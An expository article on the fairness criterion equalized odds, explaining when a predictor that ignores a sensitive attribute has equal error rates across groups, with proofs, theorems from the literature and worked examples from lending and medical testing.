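# When a predictor that ignores the sensitive attribute satisfies equalized odds, and when it does not

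## Equalized odds and predictors that ignore the sensitive attribute

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for predictors that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, interview a candidate or treat a patient. It requires the decisions to have the same error rates in every group defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age. A simpler idea, called blindness, is to withhold the sensitive attribute from the predictor. A predictor can satisfy either criterion without the other, because blindness restricts only its inputs and equalized odds applies to its decisions.

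### Decisions, outcomes and error rates

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, imagine a bank that receives more mortgage applications than it can investigate. A model predicts which applicants will repay on time, and the bank looks further only at those. Write Y for the true outcome (1 if the applicant repays on time, 0 if not), Ŷ for the model's decision (1 if the bank preselects the application, 0 if not), and A for the sensitive attribute, which in this example is age group. The bank's test data hold 6,000 experienced workers (A = 0) and 2,000 young workers (A = 1). One version of the model gives these counts:

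| Decision | Experienced, repaid | Experienced, did not repay | Young, repaid | Young, did not repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preselected (Ŷ = 1) | 1,400 | 1,200 | 140 | 540 |
| Not preselected (Ŷ = 0) | 600 | 2,800 | 60 | 1,260 |
| Total | 2,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 1,800 |

We can compute three rates from each group's two-by-two table of decision against outcome. The true positive rate is the share of people with Y = 1 who receive the decision 1. It is 70% in both groups, since 1,400 of the 2,000 experienced workers with Y = 1 and 140 of the 200 young workers with Y = 1 receive that decision. The false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 who receive the decision 1, and it is 30% in both groups. The base rate is the share of a group with Y = 1, and it differs between the groups, with 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repaying on time.

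(A medical test has the same table. Y = 1 then means having the disease, Ŷ = 1 means a positive result, and doctors know the true positive rate as sensitivity.)

### The definition

Two quantities are independent if learning one does not change the probabilities of the other. In the table, decision and age group are not independent, because the bank preselects 43% of experienced workers and only 34% of young ones. But take only the people who repaid, and the figure is 70% in both groups. Take only those who did not, and it is 30% in both. Once you know whether an applicant repaid, the age group tells you nothing more about the decision. That is conditional independence: decision and group are independent given the true outcome. In symbols it is Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, which is short for

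P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y) for all values ŷ, a and y.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defined equalized odds as this condition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Much of the later literature calls it "separation." The decision may vary with group membership, but only to the extent that the true outcome does.

For yes-or-no variables the definition comes down to two equations. It is enough to check Ŷ = 1, since the probability of Ŷ = 0 is whatever remains. And P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y) is a weighted average of the rates in the separate groups, so every group's rate equals that average exactly when the groups' rates equal one another. With two groups this leaves

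P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1),

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0).

The first line equates the true positive rates and the second equates the false positive rates. Together they require that every combination of group and outcome occurs. If no young applicant had ever repaid, the true positive rate for young applicants would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

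A perfect predictor, with Ŷ = Y for everyone, satisfies both equations because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. A constant predictor satisfies them too. If the bank preselects everybody, both rates are 1 in both groups, and if it preselects nobody, both are 0. So satisfying equalized odds does not show that a predictor is good. Hardt and colleagues treat equalized odds as a constraint and look for the predictor with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy it.

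### Three other criteria

Equal opportunity requires only the first of the two equations, the one for people with Y = 1. Under this criterion, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group.

Demographic parity requires the decision to be unconditionally independent of group (Ŷ ⊥ A), so the same share of each group receives the favorable decision (Ŷ = 1), whatever the groups' true outcomes.

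Calibration by group applies to a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment. It requires that, in every group, the share of people with Y = 1 among those with the same score equals that score. A score of 0.7 must therefore mean a 70% chance of repayment for both young and experienced workers. Calibration by group generally conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ between groups.

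The mortgage example shows how much the criteria for decisions can differ. Bargh and colleagues work out two further sets of decisions for the same applicants. The figures for a perfect predictor depend only on the base rates. Each cell gives the figure for experienced workers first, then the figure for young workers.

| Decisions | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share preselected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
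| The model above | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| Equal shares, better than chance | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |
| Equal shares, no better than chance | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Perfect predictor | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 33%, 10% |

The second row satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because young workers who will not repay are approved two and a half times as often as experienced workers who will not. Only the third row satisfies all the criteria, but its predictor is useless, since a lottery that picked 30% of applicants would have the same rates.

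That is no accident of the numbers. In a group with base rate p, the share preselected is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose equalized odds holds, so that both groups have the same TPR and FPR. Setting the two shares equal and rearranging gives

(p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR) = 0.

If a predictor satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, then either the groups have equal base rates or the predictor's true positive rate equals its false positive rate. In the second case, the decision carries no information about repayment. An informative predictor for groups with different base rates can therefore satisfy at most one of the two criteria.

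### The argument for equalized odds over demographic parity

Hardt and colleagues make two complaints against demographic parity, and credit both to Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*.

One objection to demographic parity is that it constrains what share of each group a decision-maker accepts, but not which people. A bank could accept the applicants who will repay from one group and arbitrary applicants from the other, and still match the percentages. This can happen without malice, because a lender with little data on a group will choose badly within it. It can also be deliberate, as in the "self-fulfilling prophecy" Dwork and colleagues describe, where a firm picks unqualified members of a group to build a case against the group later. They also mention a milder variant in hiring, where a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors but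 takes little care to invite the best ones. All of these cases violate equalized odds, because the true positive rate is lower for the neglected group.

The other complaint is that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor when base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues write that this predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory" because it matches what actually happens. In the mortgage example, a bank that preselects exactly the 2,000 experienced workers who will repay accepts a third of that group. To accept the same share of young workers, it must preselect about 667, at least 467 of whom will not repay. If it instead preselects only the 200 young workers who will repay, it must turn away 1,400 experienced workers who would have repaid.

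The size of the loss in practice depends on the data. Hardt and colleagues estimated it with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender to whom a wrongly granted loan costs about four and a half times as much as a wrongly refused one. The lender kept 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single cut-off for everyone, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. In this case, the argument from cost favours equal opportunity much more than equalized odds. Equalized odds loses more profit because it holds every group to the accuracy of the group that the score predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues consider that partly a virtue, since the lender bears the cost of poor prediction and so has a reason to collect better data on the groups it predicts badly.

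The objection that demographic parity reduces utility is only as strong as one's trust in the recorded outcome Y. Demographic parity does not use Y, and Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, count this as an advantage in fields such as employment and credit, where past discrimination may have shaped the records. If Y is itself biased, a predictor that reproduces it perfectly is not obviously fair. Hardt and colleagues accept this and tell users to scrutinize how they define and measure the outcome. If the outcome is well defined and measured, though, their case against demographic parity seems hard to answer.

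### Ignoring the attribute

An attribute-blind predictor does not take the sensitive attribute, A, as an input at any step up to the decision. Its decision is a function of the other features, X, alone. The bank in the mortgage example feeds its model age group, education level, income category and marital status, so the model is not attribute-blind. It would be attribute-blind if the bank dropped age group, the sensitive attribute. A predictor that computes a blind score but then uses a different cut-off for each group is not attribute-blind either, because applying the cut-offs requires A.

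"Fairness through unawareness" is the view that a predictor is fair if it ignores the sensitive attribute. Gajane and Pechenizkiy define it as making no explicit use of protected attributes in the prediction process. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) uses a stricter version that also excludes the attribute from training. The distinction matters less for error rates, since they depend on the finished predictor's decisions. A developer can use group data in training and still produce a predictor that runs without it.

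Hardt and colleagues dismiss unawareness as ineffective because of "redundant encodings", ways of predicting the protected attribute from other features. Dwork and colleagues had already described this problem in online advertising. Months of browsing history may reveal a person's sex or sexual orientation, so deleting the field where the user states it hides very little. Redlining, refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, is an older example in which address serves as a proxy for race.

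Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, and they can apply that cut-off without knowing anyone's race. In the credit data, Hardt and colleagues found that under this single cut-off, black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian borrowers who would not. The true positive rates differ, so the rule violates equal opportunity and therefore equalized odds.

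A predictor that ignores the sensitive attribute can violate equalized odds through redundant encoding, but also when the same feature means different things in different groups. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering and whose weaker students go into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An employer who looks for talent by hiring people with a background in economics gets the strong candidates from the majority and the weak ones from the minority, so the true positive rate is far lower in the minority. The employer doesn't need to guess anyone's group for this to happen, and can't correct for it while ignoring group membership.

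A predictor that ignores the sensitive attribute is not guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds, but it may still do so. I think the redundant-encoding argument alone proves less than it seems to.

In the mortgage data, young workers make up 9% of those who repaid and 31% of those who did not. Repayment is therefore correlated with age group, and almost any feature that predicts repayment well will be too. Yet a predictor that matched repayment exactly would satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues describe a less extreme case in the same paper. If a feature such as an insurance applicant's driving record relates to group membership only through the true outcome, it gives a score that satisfies equalized odds without correction.

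The driving record, the address and the economics degree may all correlate with the group, so correlation alone can't distinguish the driving record from the other two. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proves that a predictor satisfies equalized odds when its inputs are independent of group among people with the same true outcome. This result covers the driving record, but it leaves open the wider question of what must be true of the features for a predictor that ignores the sensitive attribute to have equal error rates across groups.

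## The condition on the features that guarantees equal error rates

Equalized odds holds by definition when Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, but that is no help to someone who has a set of features and wants to know whether a predictor built on them will have equal error rates. For that we need a claim that starts from the features:

If X ⊥ A | Y, and the decision depends only on X, then Ŷ ⊥ A | Y.

The premise about the features, X ⊥ A | Y, is class-conditional independence. If X is an insurance applicant's driving record and A is sex, it would mean that men's and women's records have the same distribution among people who will have an accident, and likewise among people who will not. The records may still differ a great deal overall if one sex has more accidents. The premise about the decision, blindness, rules out using A either to make the prediction or to adjust the output afterwards.

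Class-conditional independence is sufficient but not necessary for a blind predictor to satisfy equalized odds, since some rules equalize the error rates without it. *Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) mentions it as an easy special case of a theorem about exactly which rules satisfy equalized odds. Whether a real feature meets the condition depends on the causal relationships among group, outcome and feature.

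### The proof

Suppose the features X take finitely many values x, and let d(x) be the probability that a person with features x receives the decision 1. For a fixed rule, d(x) is always 0 or 1. A predictor that breaks ties by tossing a fair coin has d(x) = 1/2 at the tied values. The coin toss has to be independent of A and Y given X, so that among people with the same features, the probability of decision 1 does not depend on group or outcome.

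Now fix a group a and an outcome y. Sort the people with A = a and Y = y by their features, and add up the shares who receive the decision 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Σₓ P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = a, Y = y) × P(X = x | A = a, Y = y).

This line is the law of total probability, and it holds for any predictor. Because the decision depends only on X and perhaps the coin, the first factor is d(x), whatever the group and outcome:

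= Σₓ d(x) × P(X = x | A = a, Y = y).

Class-conditional independence allows us to drop a from the remaining probability:

= Σₓ d(x) × P(X = x | Y = y).

The group no longer appears, so the result is the same for every a. Setting y = 1 gives equal true positive rates and setting y = 0 gives equal false positive rates, so the predictor satisfies equalized odds.

For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum. The outcome also doesn't have to be yes-or-no. Tang and Zhang state the special case for a continuous outcome, such as income.

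For deterministic rules, the result is an instance of a general property of conditional independence, which Dawid (2014) lists as "decomposition" in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*. If A is independent of X given Y, then A is also independent of any function of X given Y. The same argument without conditioning on Y shows that a blind predictor satisfies demographic parity if X ⊥ A.

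Real data will rarely satisfy the condition exactly, but the proof degrades gracefully. Before we drop a, the difference between two groups' rates is

Σₓ d(x) × [P(X = x | A = 0, Y = y) − P(X = x | A = 1, Y = y)].

Since d(x) lies between 0 and 1, this difference is largest when d(x) is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 elsewhere. The sum of the positive brackets is the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions, which bounds the difference in either direction. If that distance is 0.03 among people with Y = 1, no blind predictor can have true positive rates more than 3 percentage points apart. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) measures a violation of equalized odds by the larger of the gaps within the two outcome classes. For a blind predictor, this measure cannot exceed the larger of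 the two classes' total variation distances.

*An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025), which studies how to compress data for a prediction task, assumes the condition that the data and the sensitive attribute are correlated only through the task. It then adds equalized odds as a constraint on the compressed data. If the compression uses only the original data, the constraint is redundant, because the proof above shows that the compressed data already satisfies it.

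### A test that meets the condition

Suppose that 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 have a disease. A test comes out positive for 80% of the people who have it and for 10% of the people who do not, in both groups. The test result is the only feature, and a doctor treats everyone who tests positive. With 1,000 people in each group, the expected counts are these:

| Result | Group 0, diseased | Group 0, healthy | Group 1, diseased | Group 1, healthy |
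| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive (Ŷ = 1) | 480 | 40 | 240 | 70 |
| Negative (Ŷ = 0) | 120 | 360 | 60 | 630 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 300 | 700 |

The true positive rate is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.1 in both groups, as the proof requires. Yet the doctor treats 52% of group 0 and only 31% of group 1. The gap of 21 points is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, 0.3 × 0.7. Anyone who screened features by their correlation with group would discard this test, although its error rates are equal. (Equal error rates do not make a positive result equally reliable, and it is right more often in group 0.)

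*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* also proves that the condition still holds when the base rates change. If the disease spreads in group 1 until half the group has it, the doctor will treat 45% of the group instead of 31%, but the true and false positive rates will stay at 0.8 and 0.1. This assumes that the test works as before among both the diseased and the healthy. The paper gives the example of a disease that becomes more prevalent in one group because doctors update the diagnostic criteria to fit that group better. This example seems risky because the new criteria may include milder cases. If the test misses a larger share of those, its true positive rate will fall in that group and the condition will no longer hold.

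### Decisions that use more than the features

A predictor that ignores the sensitive attribute can fail even when nothing is wrong with the features. Suppose the laboratory reports positive results as either strong or weak. In each group, 50% of diseased people have a strong result, 30% a weak one and 20% a negative one. For healthy people, the figures are 2%, 8% and 90%. Treating everyone with a strong or weak result gives the table above.

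Now suppose the doctor treats a patient only if the probability of disease is at least 80%. A strong result meets that threshold in both groups. A weak result means an 85% chance of disease in group 0, where 180 of the 212 people with weak results have the disease, but only a 62% chance in group 1, where 90 of 146 do. So the doctor treats patients with weak results in group 0 but not in group 1. The true positive rates become 0.8 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1, and the false positive rates become 0.1 and 0.02. The test is the same, but the doctor now applies a different threshold to its result in each group.

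Using the group makes the doctor's estimate of each patient's risk more accurate, so the doctor isn't being careless. Hardt and colleagues discuss the same situation with a feature that satisfies the condition. When base rates differ, the statistically best predictor combines that feature with the group. This predictor violates equalized odds, and they remark that it seems to be "profiling".

A human who reviews the predictor's output can also make the final decisions depend on the sensitive attribute. Suppose both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and a reviewer cancels a quarter of positive results at random. If she does this in both groups, the rates fall to 0.6 and 0.075 in both, and equalized odds still holds. If she does it only in group 1, the rates fall only in that group, and equalized odds fails.

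Reviewers usually know things that the predictor does not, but the second line of the proof still holds if the chance of a positive decision depends on y as well as x, as long as it doesn't depend on a. A reviewer with extra evidence about the disease therefore preserves equalized odds if, among people with the same test result and the same true outcome, that evidence has the same distribution in both groups. If the distribution differs, her decisions can make the error rates unequal even if she doesn't know who belongs to which group.

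This problem also occurs in practice, among judges who receive algorithmic advice. Albright, in slides on algorithmic bail recommendations, reports that judges depart from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), Stevenson and Doleac found that race predicts departures from the algorithm's advice in sentencing, with Black offenders receiving longer sentences.

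Such gaps are a warning sign, but they don't prove that the judges' error rates are unequal. When base rates differ, people with the same score can have different chances of the outcome, as the patients with weak results did. A reviewer with good independent evidence would then treat the groups differently at the same score, even if she ignored group membership. Telling this apart from a reaction to race requires comparing people with the same score and the same true outcome, which is hard in bail cases because nobody observes whether a detained defendant would have reoffended.

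Overrides do not always widen disparities. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where staff chose which reports about children to investigate. Without an algorithm, the share of reports they investigated was 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for other children. Staff who used the algorithm produced smaller disparities than staff alone, and smaller than the researchers estimated for the algorithm alone. By contrast, RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* reports that racial disparities in detention shrink as judges follow the recommendations more. Both findings concern how often each group is investigated or detained, so they bear on demographic parity more directly than on equalized odds. An organisation that relies on the guarantee has to check the error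 rates of the final decisions, after any override.

### Features that are independent of the group, but not given the outcome

Features with no correlation to the group are enough for demographic parity, but *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) points out that they are not enough for equalized odds. A small example with two coins shows why.

Let X and A be independent fair coins, so X carries no information about A. Let the chance that Y = 1 be 0.1 if both coins show 0, 0.5 if exactly one of them shows 1, and 0.9 if both show 1. With 200 people in each group, the expected counts are:

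| Feature | Group 0, Y = 1 | Group 0, Y = 0 | Group 1, Y = 1 | Group 1, Y = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X = 1 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| X = 0 | 10 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 140 | 60 |

The rule Ŷ = X ignores the sensitive attribute and accepts half of each group. But its true positive rate is 50/60 = 0.83 in group 0 and 90/140 = 0.64 in group 1, and its false positive rate is 50/140 = 0.36 in group 0 and 10/60 = 0.17 in group 1.

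The error rates differ because people with the same value of X have different chances of Y = 1 in the two groups. In group 0, people with X = 0 rarely have Y = 1, so nearly everyone with Y = 1 has X = 1 and the rule accepts them. In group 1, half the people with X = 0 have Y = 1, and the rule rejects all of them. So among people with Y = 1, X does carry information about A.

The base rates here are 30% and 70%, and the previous section showed that an informative predictor with equal acceptance rates cannot satisfy equalized odds when base rates differ. But equalized odds can also fail when base rates are equal. Suppose we keep the two fair coins, but in group 0 the chance that Y = 1 is 0.1 for X = 0 and 0.9 for X = 1, while in group 1 it is 0.5 for both. Now half of each group has Y = 1, and the rule Ŷ = X still accepts half of each group. The true and false positive rates are 0.9 and 0.1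 in group 0, but both are 0.5 in group 1. They differ because X predicts Y only in group 0, even though X = 1 is equally common in both groups.

So neither independence from the group nor class-conditional independence implies the other. The medical test satisfies only class-conditional independence, and the coin satisfies only independence from the group.

### Only the features in use have to qualify

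An applicant's data usually contains something that reveals their group, but this does not matter if the predictor ignores it. Let Z be whatever the predictor uses from the data, which may be one column or a summary of many. The proof works with Z in place of X throughout, so Z ⊥ A | Y is enough to guarantee equal error rates.

Hardt and colleagues pair the driving record with a second feature, such as the languages a person speaks at home, which may reveal the group completely. The two features together then violate class-conditional independence, because the group can be determined from them. A predictor that uses the driving record alone still satisfies equalized odds. But a developer who trains for accuracy has a reason to include the languages too, since they improve the prediction when base rates differ between groups.

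When a predictor uses several features, the condition has to hold for all of them jointly, not just for each one separately. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip regardless of group or outcome, and X₂ equals X₁ in group 0 and is its opposite in group 1. Each feature by itself is a fair coin flip in both groups and for both outcomes, so each satisfies the condition. Yet a rule that accepts people whose two features match accepts everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1. Checking each feature separately is enough if the features are independent of one another among people with the same group and outcome. Real features seldom are, so an audit that compares one feature at a time can miss the problem.

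### Scores and ROC curves

Many predictors compute a score R and then decide by accepting everyone with R > t, where t is a threshold. If the score depends only on X, so does the decision at any given threshold. The proof therefore applies to every threshold, and under class-conditional independence the groups have the same true positive and false positive rates at each one.

This is usually shown with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. For the medical test with strong and weak results, the curve starts at (0, 0), where the doctor treats nobody. It passes through (0.02, 0.5), where the doctor treats only strong results, and (0.1, 0.8), where the doctor also treats weak results, and ends at (1, 1), where the doctor treats everyone. Both groups have this curve, and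 each threshold puts them at the same point on it.

Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds for a score as R ⊥ A | Y and show that it holds exactly when the groups' ROC curves agree at every threshold. Any decision based on such a score alone then satisfies equalized odds too. A lender can therefore raise or lower a common cut-off as costs change and still have equal error rates across groups. Randomized rules, such as accepting high scores and drawing lots among middling ones, also keep the error rates equal.

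People outside the company can use this result to test features they can't see. If a blind score has different ROC curves in different groups, its features must violate class-conditional independence. In the American credit data, the curves of the four racial groups differ, and the score predicts best for white borrowers. So if race is not an input to the score, the features behind it can't be independent of race among people with the same repayment outcome. But identical curves don't show that every feature in the file meets the condition, because the score might not use the ones that violate it.

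Two groups can also have identical curves but different error rates. For example, the score might be the doctor's probability of disease. For strong, weak and negative results, it is 97%, 85% and 25% in group 0, and 91%, 62% and 9% in group 1. The results rank in the same order in both groups, so both curves run through (0.02, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.8) and coincide. But a threshold of 80% puts group 0 at (0.1, 0.8) and group 1 at (0.02, 0.5).

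Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" rather than "identical". A decision-maker can correct such a score by choosing a separate threshold for each group, but this requires knowing each person's group. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, also warn that curves can overlap despite disparate impacts. An auditor should therefore mark the thresholds on each curve or compare the groups' error rates at the threshold in use.

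## The exact condition, and what randomization adds

Class-conditional independence guarantees equal error rates across groups for every blind predictor built on a feature. A particular predictor may have equal error rates under a much weaker condition, because it can assign the same decision to many feature values, and differences between the groups can cancel across those values.

Suppose a lender knows only where applicants keep their savings. The table gives the shares among people who will repay (Y = 1) and people who will not (Y = 0).

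| Savings | Group 0, Y = 1 | Group 1, Y = 1 | Group 0, Y = 0 | Group 1, Y = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Credit union | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

This feature violates class-conditional independence, since repayers in group 0 favour banks and repayers in group 1 favour credit unions. But a lender who accepts everyone with savings has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.3 in both groups, because the groups differ only in their choice of institution, which the rule ignores.

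If the lender becomes stricter and accepts only people with bank savings, the true positive rates become 0.5 and 0.3 and the false positive rates become 0.1 and 0.2. Under class-conditional independence, the rates would stay equal across groups when the lender tightened the rule, but here they are equal for one rule and have to be checked again for any other.

### The condition for deterministic rules

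A deterministic rule gives the same decision to everyone with the same inputs. Tang and Zhang worked out when such a rule satisfies equalized odds, allowing it to use the sensitive attribute as well as the features. Write S(a) for the set of feature values that the rule accepts in group a. For a blind rule, this set is the same in every group. The main part of their theorem requires, for all groups a and a′ and for each outcome y,

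P(X ∈ S(a) | A = a, Y = y) = P(X ∈ S(a′) | A = a′, Y = y).

Among people with Y = 1, the accepted values must have the same total probability in every group, and the same must hold among people with Y = 0. The probabilities of the individual values may differ between groups, as they do for banks and credit unions.

This condition nearly restates equalized odds, because its two sides are the groups' true positive rates (for y = 1) or false positive rates (for y = 0). But it shows that a developer would have to choose accepted feature values whose totals are equal across the groups. A developer who chooses those values for accuracy has no particular reason to expect equal totals, and with only a few feature values there may be no choice that balances them.

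The theorem also requires every group to contain some feature value that leads to acceptance and some value that leads to rejection. This requirement is wrong as stated, because a constant rule always satisfies equalized odds. If a lender accepts everybody, for example, no value leads to rejection, so the theorem implies that equalized odds fails. The error comes from a step in the proof that divides by the probability of a decision, which is zero if nobody receives that decision. For rules that accept some people and reject others, the requirement follows from the equation above. We can therefore drop it, and the equation alone is the exact condition.

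Tang and Zhang illustrate the theorem with a binary feature X and two groups. Two thirds of group 0 and a quarter of group 1 have Y = 1. They consider two versions of the feature, which I will call mirrored and unmirrored:

| Chance that X = 1 | Group 0, Y = 1 | Group 1, Y = 1 | Group 0, Y = 0 | Group 1, Y = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mirrored | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Unmirrored | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

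In the mirrored data, X = 1 means the same thing in group 0 as X = 0 does in group 1. A rule that accepts X = 1 in group 0 and X = 0 in group 1 has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.3 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds by using the sensitive attribute. A blind rule satisfies equalized odds here only if it is constant. Accepting everyone with X = 1, for example, gives a true positive rate of 0.8 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1.

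For the unmirrored data, Tang and Zhang conclude that no deterministic rule works. There are sixteen such rules, one for each way of assigning a decision to the four combinations of A and X, and only the two constant ones satisfy equalized odds.

This difficulty is worst when features take few values. A lender that knows each applicant's income to the cent can accept people in a middle income band only when the last digit is even. That rule is deterministic but behaves almost exactly like a coin toss, so it can balance the groups in ways that a rule based on a single binary feature can't.

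### Linear predictors of a continuous outcome

Tang and Zhang have a stronger negative result for outcomes such as income. In their model, the sensitive attribute A influences a measured feature X and an unmeasured one H, and both of these influence the outcome:

X = qA + E_X,

H = bA + E_H,

Y = cX + rH + E_Y.

Here q, b, c and r are constants, and the E terms are noise, independent of one another and of A. A linear predictor has the form Ŷ = αA + βX with β ≠ 0, and it is blind if α = 0. The noise in Y that does not come through X is E = rE_H + E_Y.

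The theorem assumes that X affects Y, that A and Y are dependent, and that E_X and E have smooth densities that are positive everywhere. If E_X and E are not both Gaussian, then no linear predictor of this form satisfies equalized odds, whether or not it uses A.

The proof uses the logarithm of the joint density of A, Ŷ and Y. If Ŷ is independent of A given Y, this logarithm splits into a part without A and a part without Ŷ, so its mixed second derivative in A and Ŷ must be zero everywhere. That derivative is the sum of a term from the curvature of the log density of E_X and a term from the curvature of the log density of E, and only the second depends on y. For the sum to stay at zero as y varies, the curvature for E must be constant, and only a Gaussian has a log density with constant curvature. The term for E_X must then be constant too, so E_X is also Gaussian.

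When both are Gaussian, with variances σ_X² and σ_E², equalized odds holds for exactly one ratio of the coefficients:

α/β = (bcrσ_X² − qσ_E²) / (c²σ_X² + σ_E²).

A blind predictor therefore satisfies equalized odds only if bcrσ_X² happens to equal qσ_E². Otherwise, the predictor has to use A. With q = 0.7, b = 0.6, c = 0.9, r = 0.6 and a variance of 1 for each of the three noise terms, a predictor that gives X a weight of 1 must give A a weight of about −0.29.

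Tang and Zhang also prove that, under mild assumptions, a predictor with a random element can satisfy equalized odds for continuous outcomes without being useless. To test this, they trained neural networks with and without random noise as an extra input, penalizing violations of equalized odds in both cases. In each of ten repetitions, they tested statistically for dependence between the prediction and A given Y. When the noise in the data was uniform, the networks without random input passed once and those with it passed eight times. For Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the counts were zero and nine.

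Passing means only that the test found no dependence. The penalty also made both kinds of network much less accurate, with a mean squared error of about 0.06, compared with 0.003 or 0.004 for a model trained without it. The theorem doesn't cover the networks, because they are nonlinear, or these noise distributions, because they break its assumptions about densities. So the experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers, but it doesn't confirm the theorem.

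Adding random noise does not automatically help a predictor satisfy equalized odds. On data about violent crime in American communities, adding random input to a linear model gave no clear improvement. Tang and Zhang explain that if the linear part violates equalized odds, independent noise will not repair the violation, so the randomness has to depend on the inputs.

### What a blind rule can do by lot

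In ordinary prediction, randomizing decisions never improves accuracy, because the same decision is best for everyone with the same features. Under a fairness constraint, randomizing can improve accuracy. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give a small example in which the only deterministic rules that satisfy demographic parity are the constant ones, which have an error of 1/2. Everyone in one group has the same features, so a deterministic rule must accept all of them or none. A randomized rule can accept half of them, which lowers the error to 3/8.

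That rule sees group membership. For a blind lottery and equalized odds, linear algebra gives a complete answer when there are two groups and finitely many feature values. Let d(x) again be the probability that the rule accepts a person with features x. For each value x, define the two between-group differences

D₁(x) = P(X = x | A = 0, Y = 1) − P(X = x | A = 1, Y = 1),

D₀(x) = P(X = x | A = 0, Y = 0) − P(X = x | A = 1, Y = 0).

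Equalized odds is then two linear equations in the acceptance probabilities:

Σₓ d(x)D₁(x) = 0 and Σₓ d(x)D₀(x) = 0.

Constant rules always solve them, since D₁ and D₀ each sum to zero. To find out whether an informative rule exists as well, define

G(x) = P(X = x | A = 0, Y = 1) − P(X = x | A = 0, Y = 0).

The sum Σₓ d(x)G(x) is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate in group 0, and the rule is informative if this is not zero. (Under equalized odds, group 1 has the same difference.)

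An informative solution exists exactly when G lies outside the span of D₁ and D₀, meaning that no numbers s and t give G = sD₁ + tD₀. If such numbers exist, any d that solves the two equations also makes Σₓ d(x)G(x) zero, so the rule is uninformative. If they do not, let V be the part of G perpendicular to both D₁ and D₀, and let d(x) = 1/2 + εV(x), with ε positive and small enough to keep every d(x) between 0 and 1. This rule solves both equations because the constant 1/2 contributes nothing and V is perpendicular to D₁ and D₀. Its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by ε times the squared length of V.

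In the savings example, D₁ is (0.2, −0.2, 0) and D₀ is (−0.1, 0.1, 0). Each is a multiple of the other, so both equations hold exactly when bank customers and credit-union customers have the same chance of acceptance. G is (0.4, 0.1, −0.5), which is not a multiple of (1, −1, 0), so informative rules exist. The best of them accepts everyone with savings.

If a binary feature violates class-conditional independence, only constant acceptance probabilities satisfy equalized odds. The entries of D₁, D₀ and G sum to zero, so with two feature values all three are multiples of (1, −1). The violation makes at least one of D₁ and D₀ nonzero, so the other two vectors are multiples of it.

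*Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) shows how abruptly equalized odds can raise the error of a blind rule. Take two equally large groups in which half the people repay, and a yes-or-no signal of repayment that is wrong 5% of the time in both. Following the signal satisfies equalized odds and has an error of 5%. Now suppose the signal is never wrong in group 0 and wrong 10% of the time in group 1. Following it still has an average error of 5%, but it violates equalized odds. A blind rule that satisfies equalized odds must now ignore the signal, so its error is 50%.

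Much of this collapse comes from requiring exact equality. Always following the uneven signal leaves gaps of 10 percentage points in both error rates. A lender who accepts gaps of 5 points can follow the signal half the time and toss a coin otherwise, which gives an error of 27.5%.
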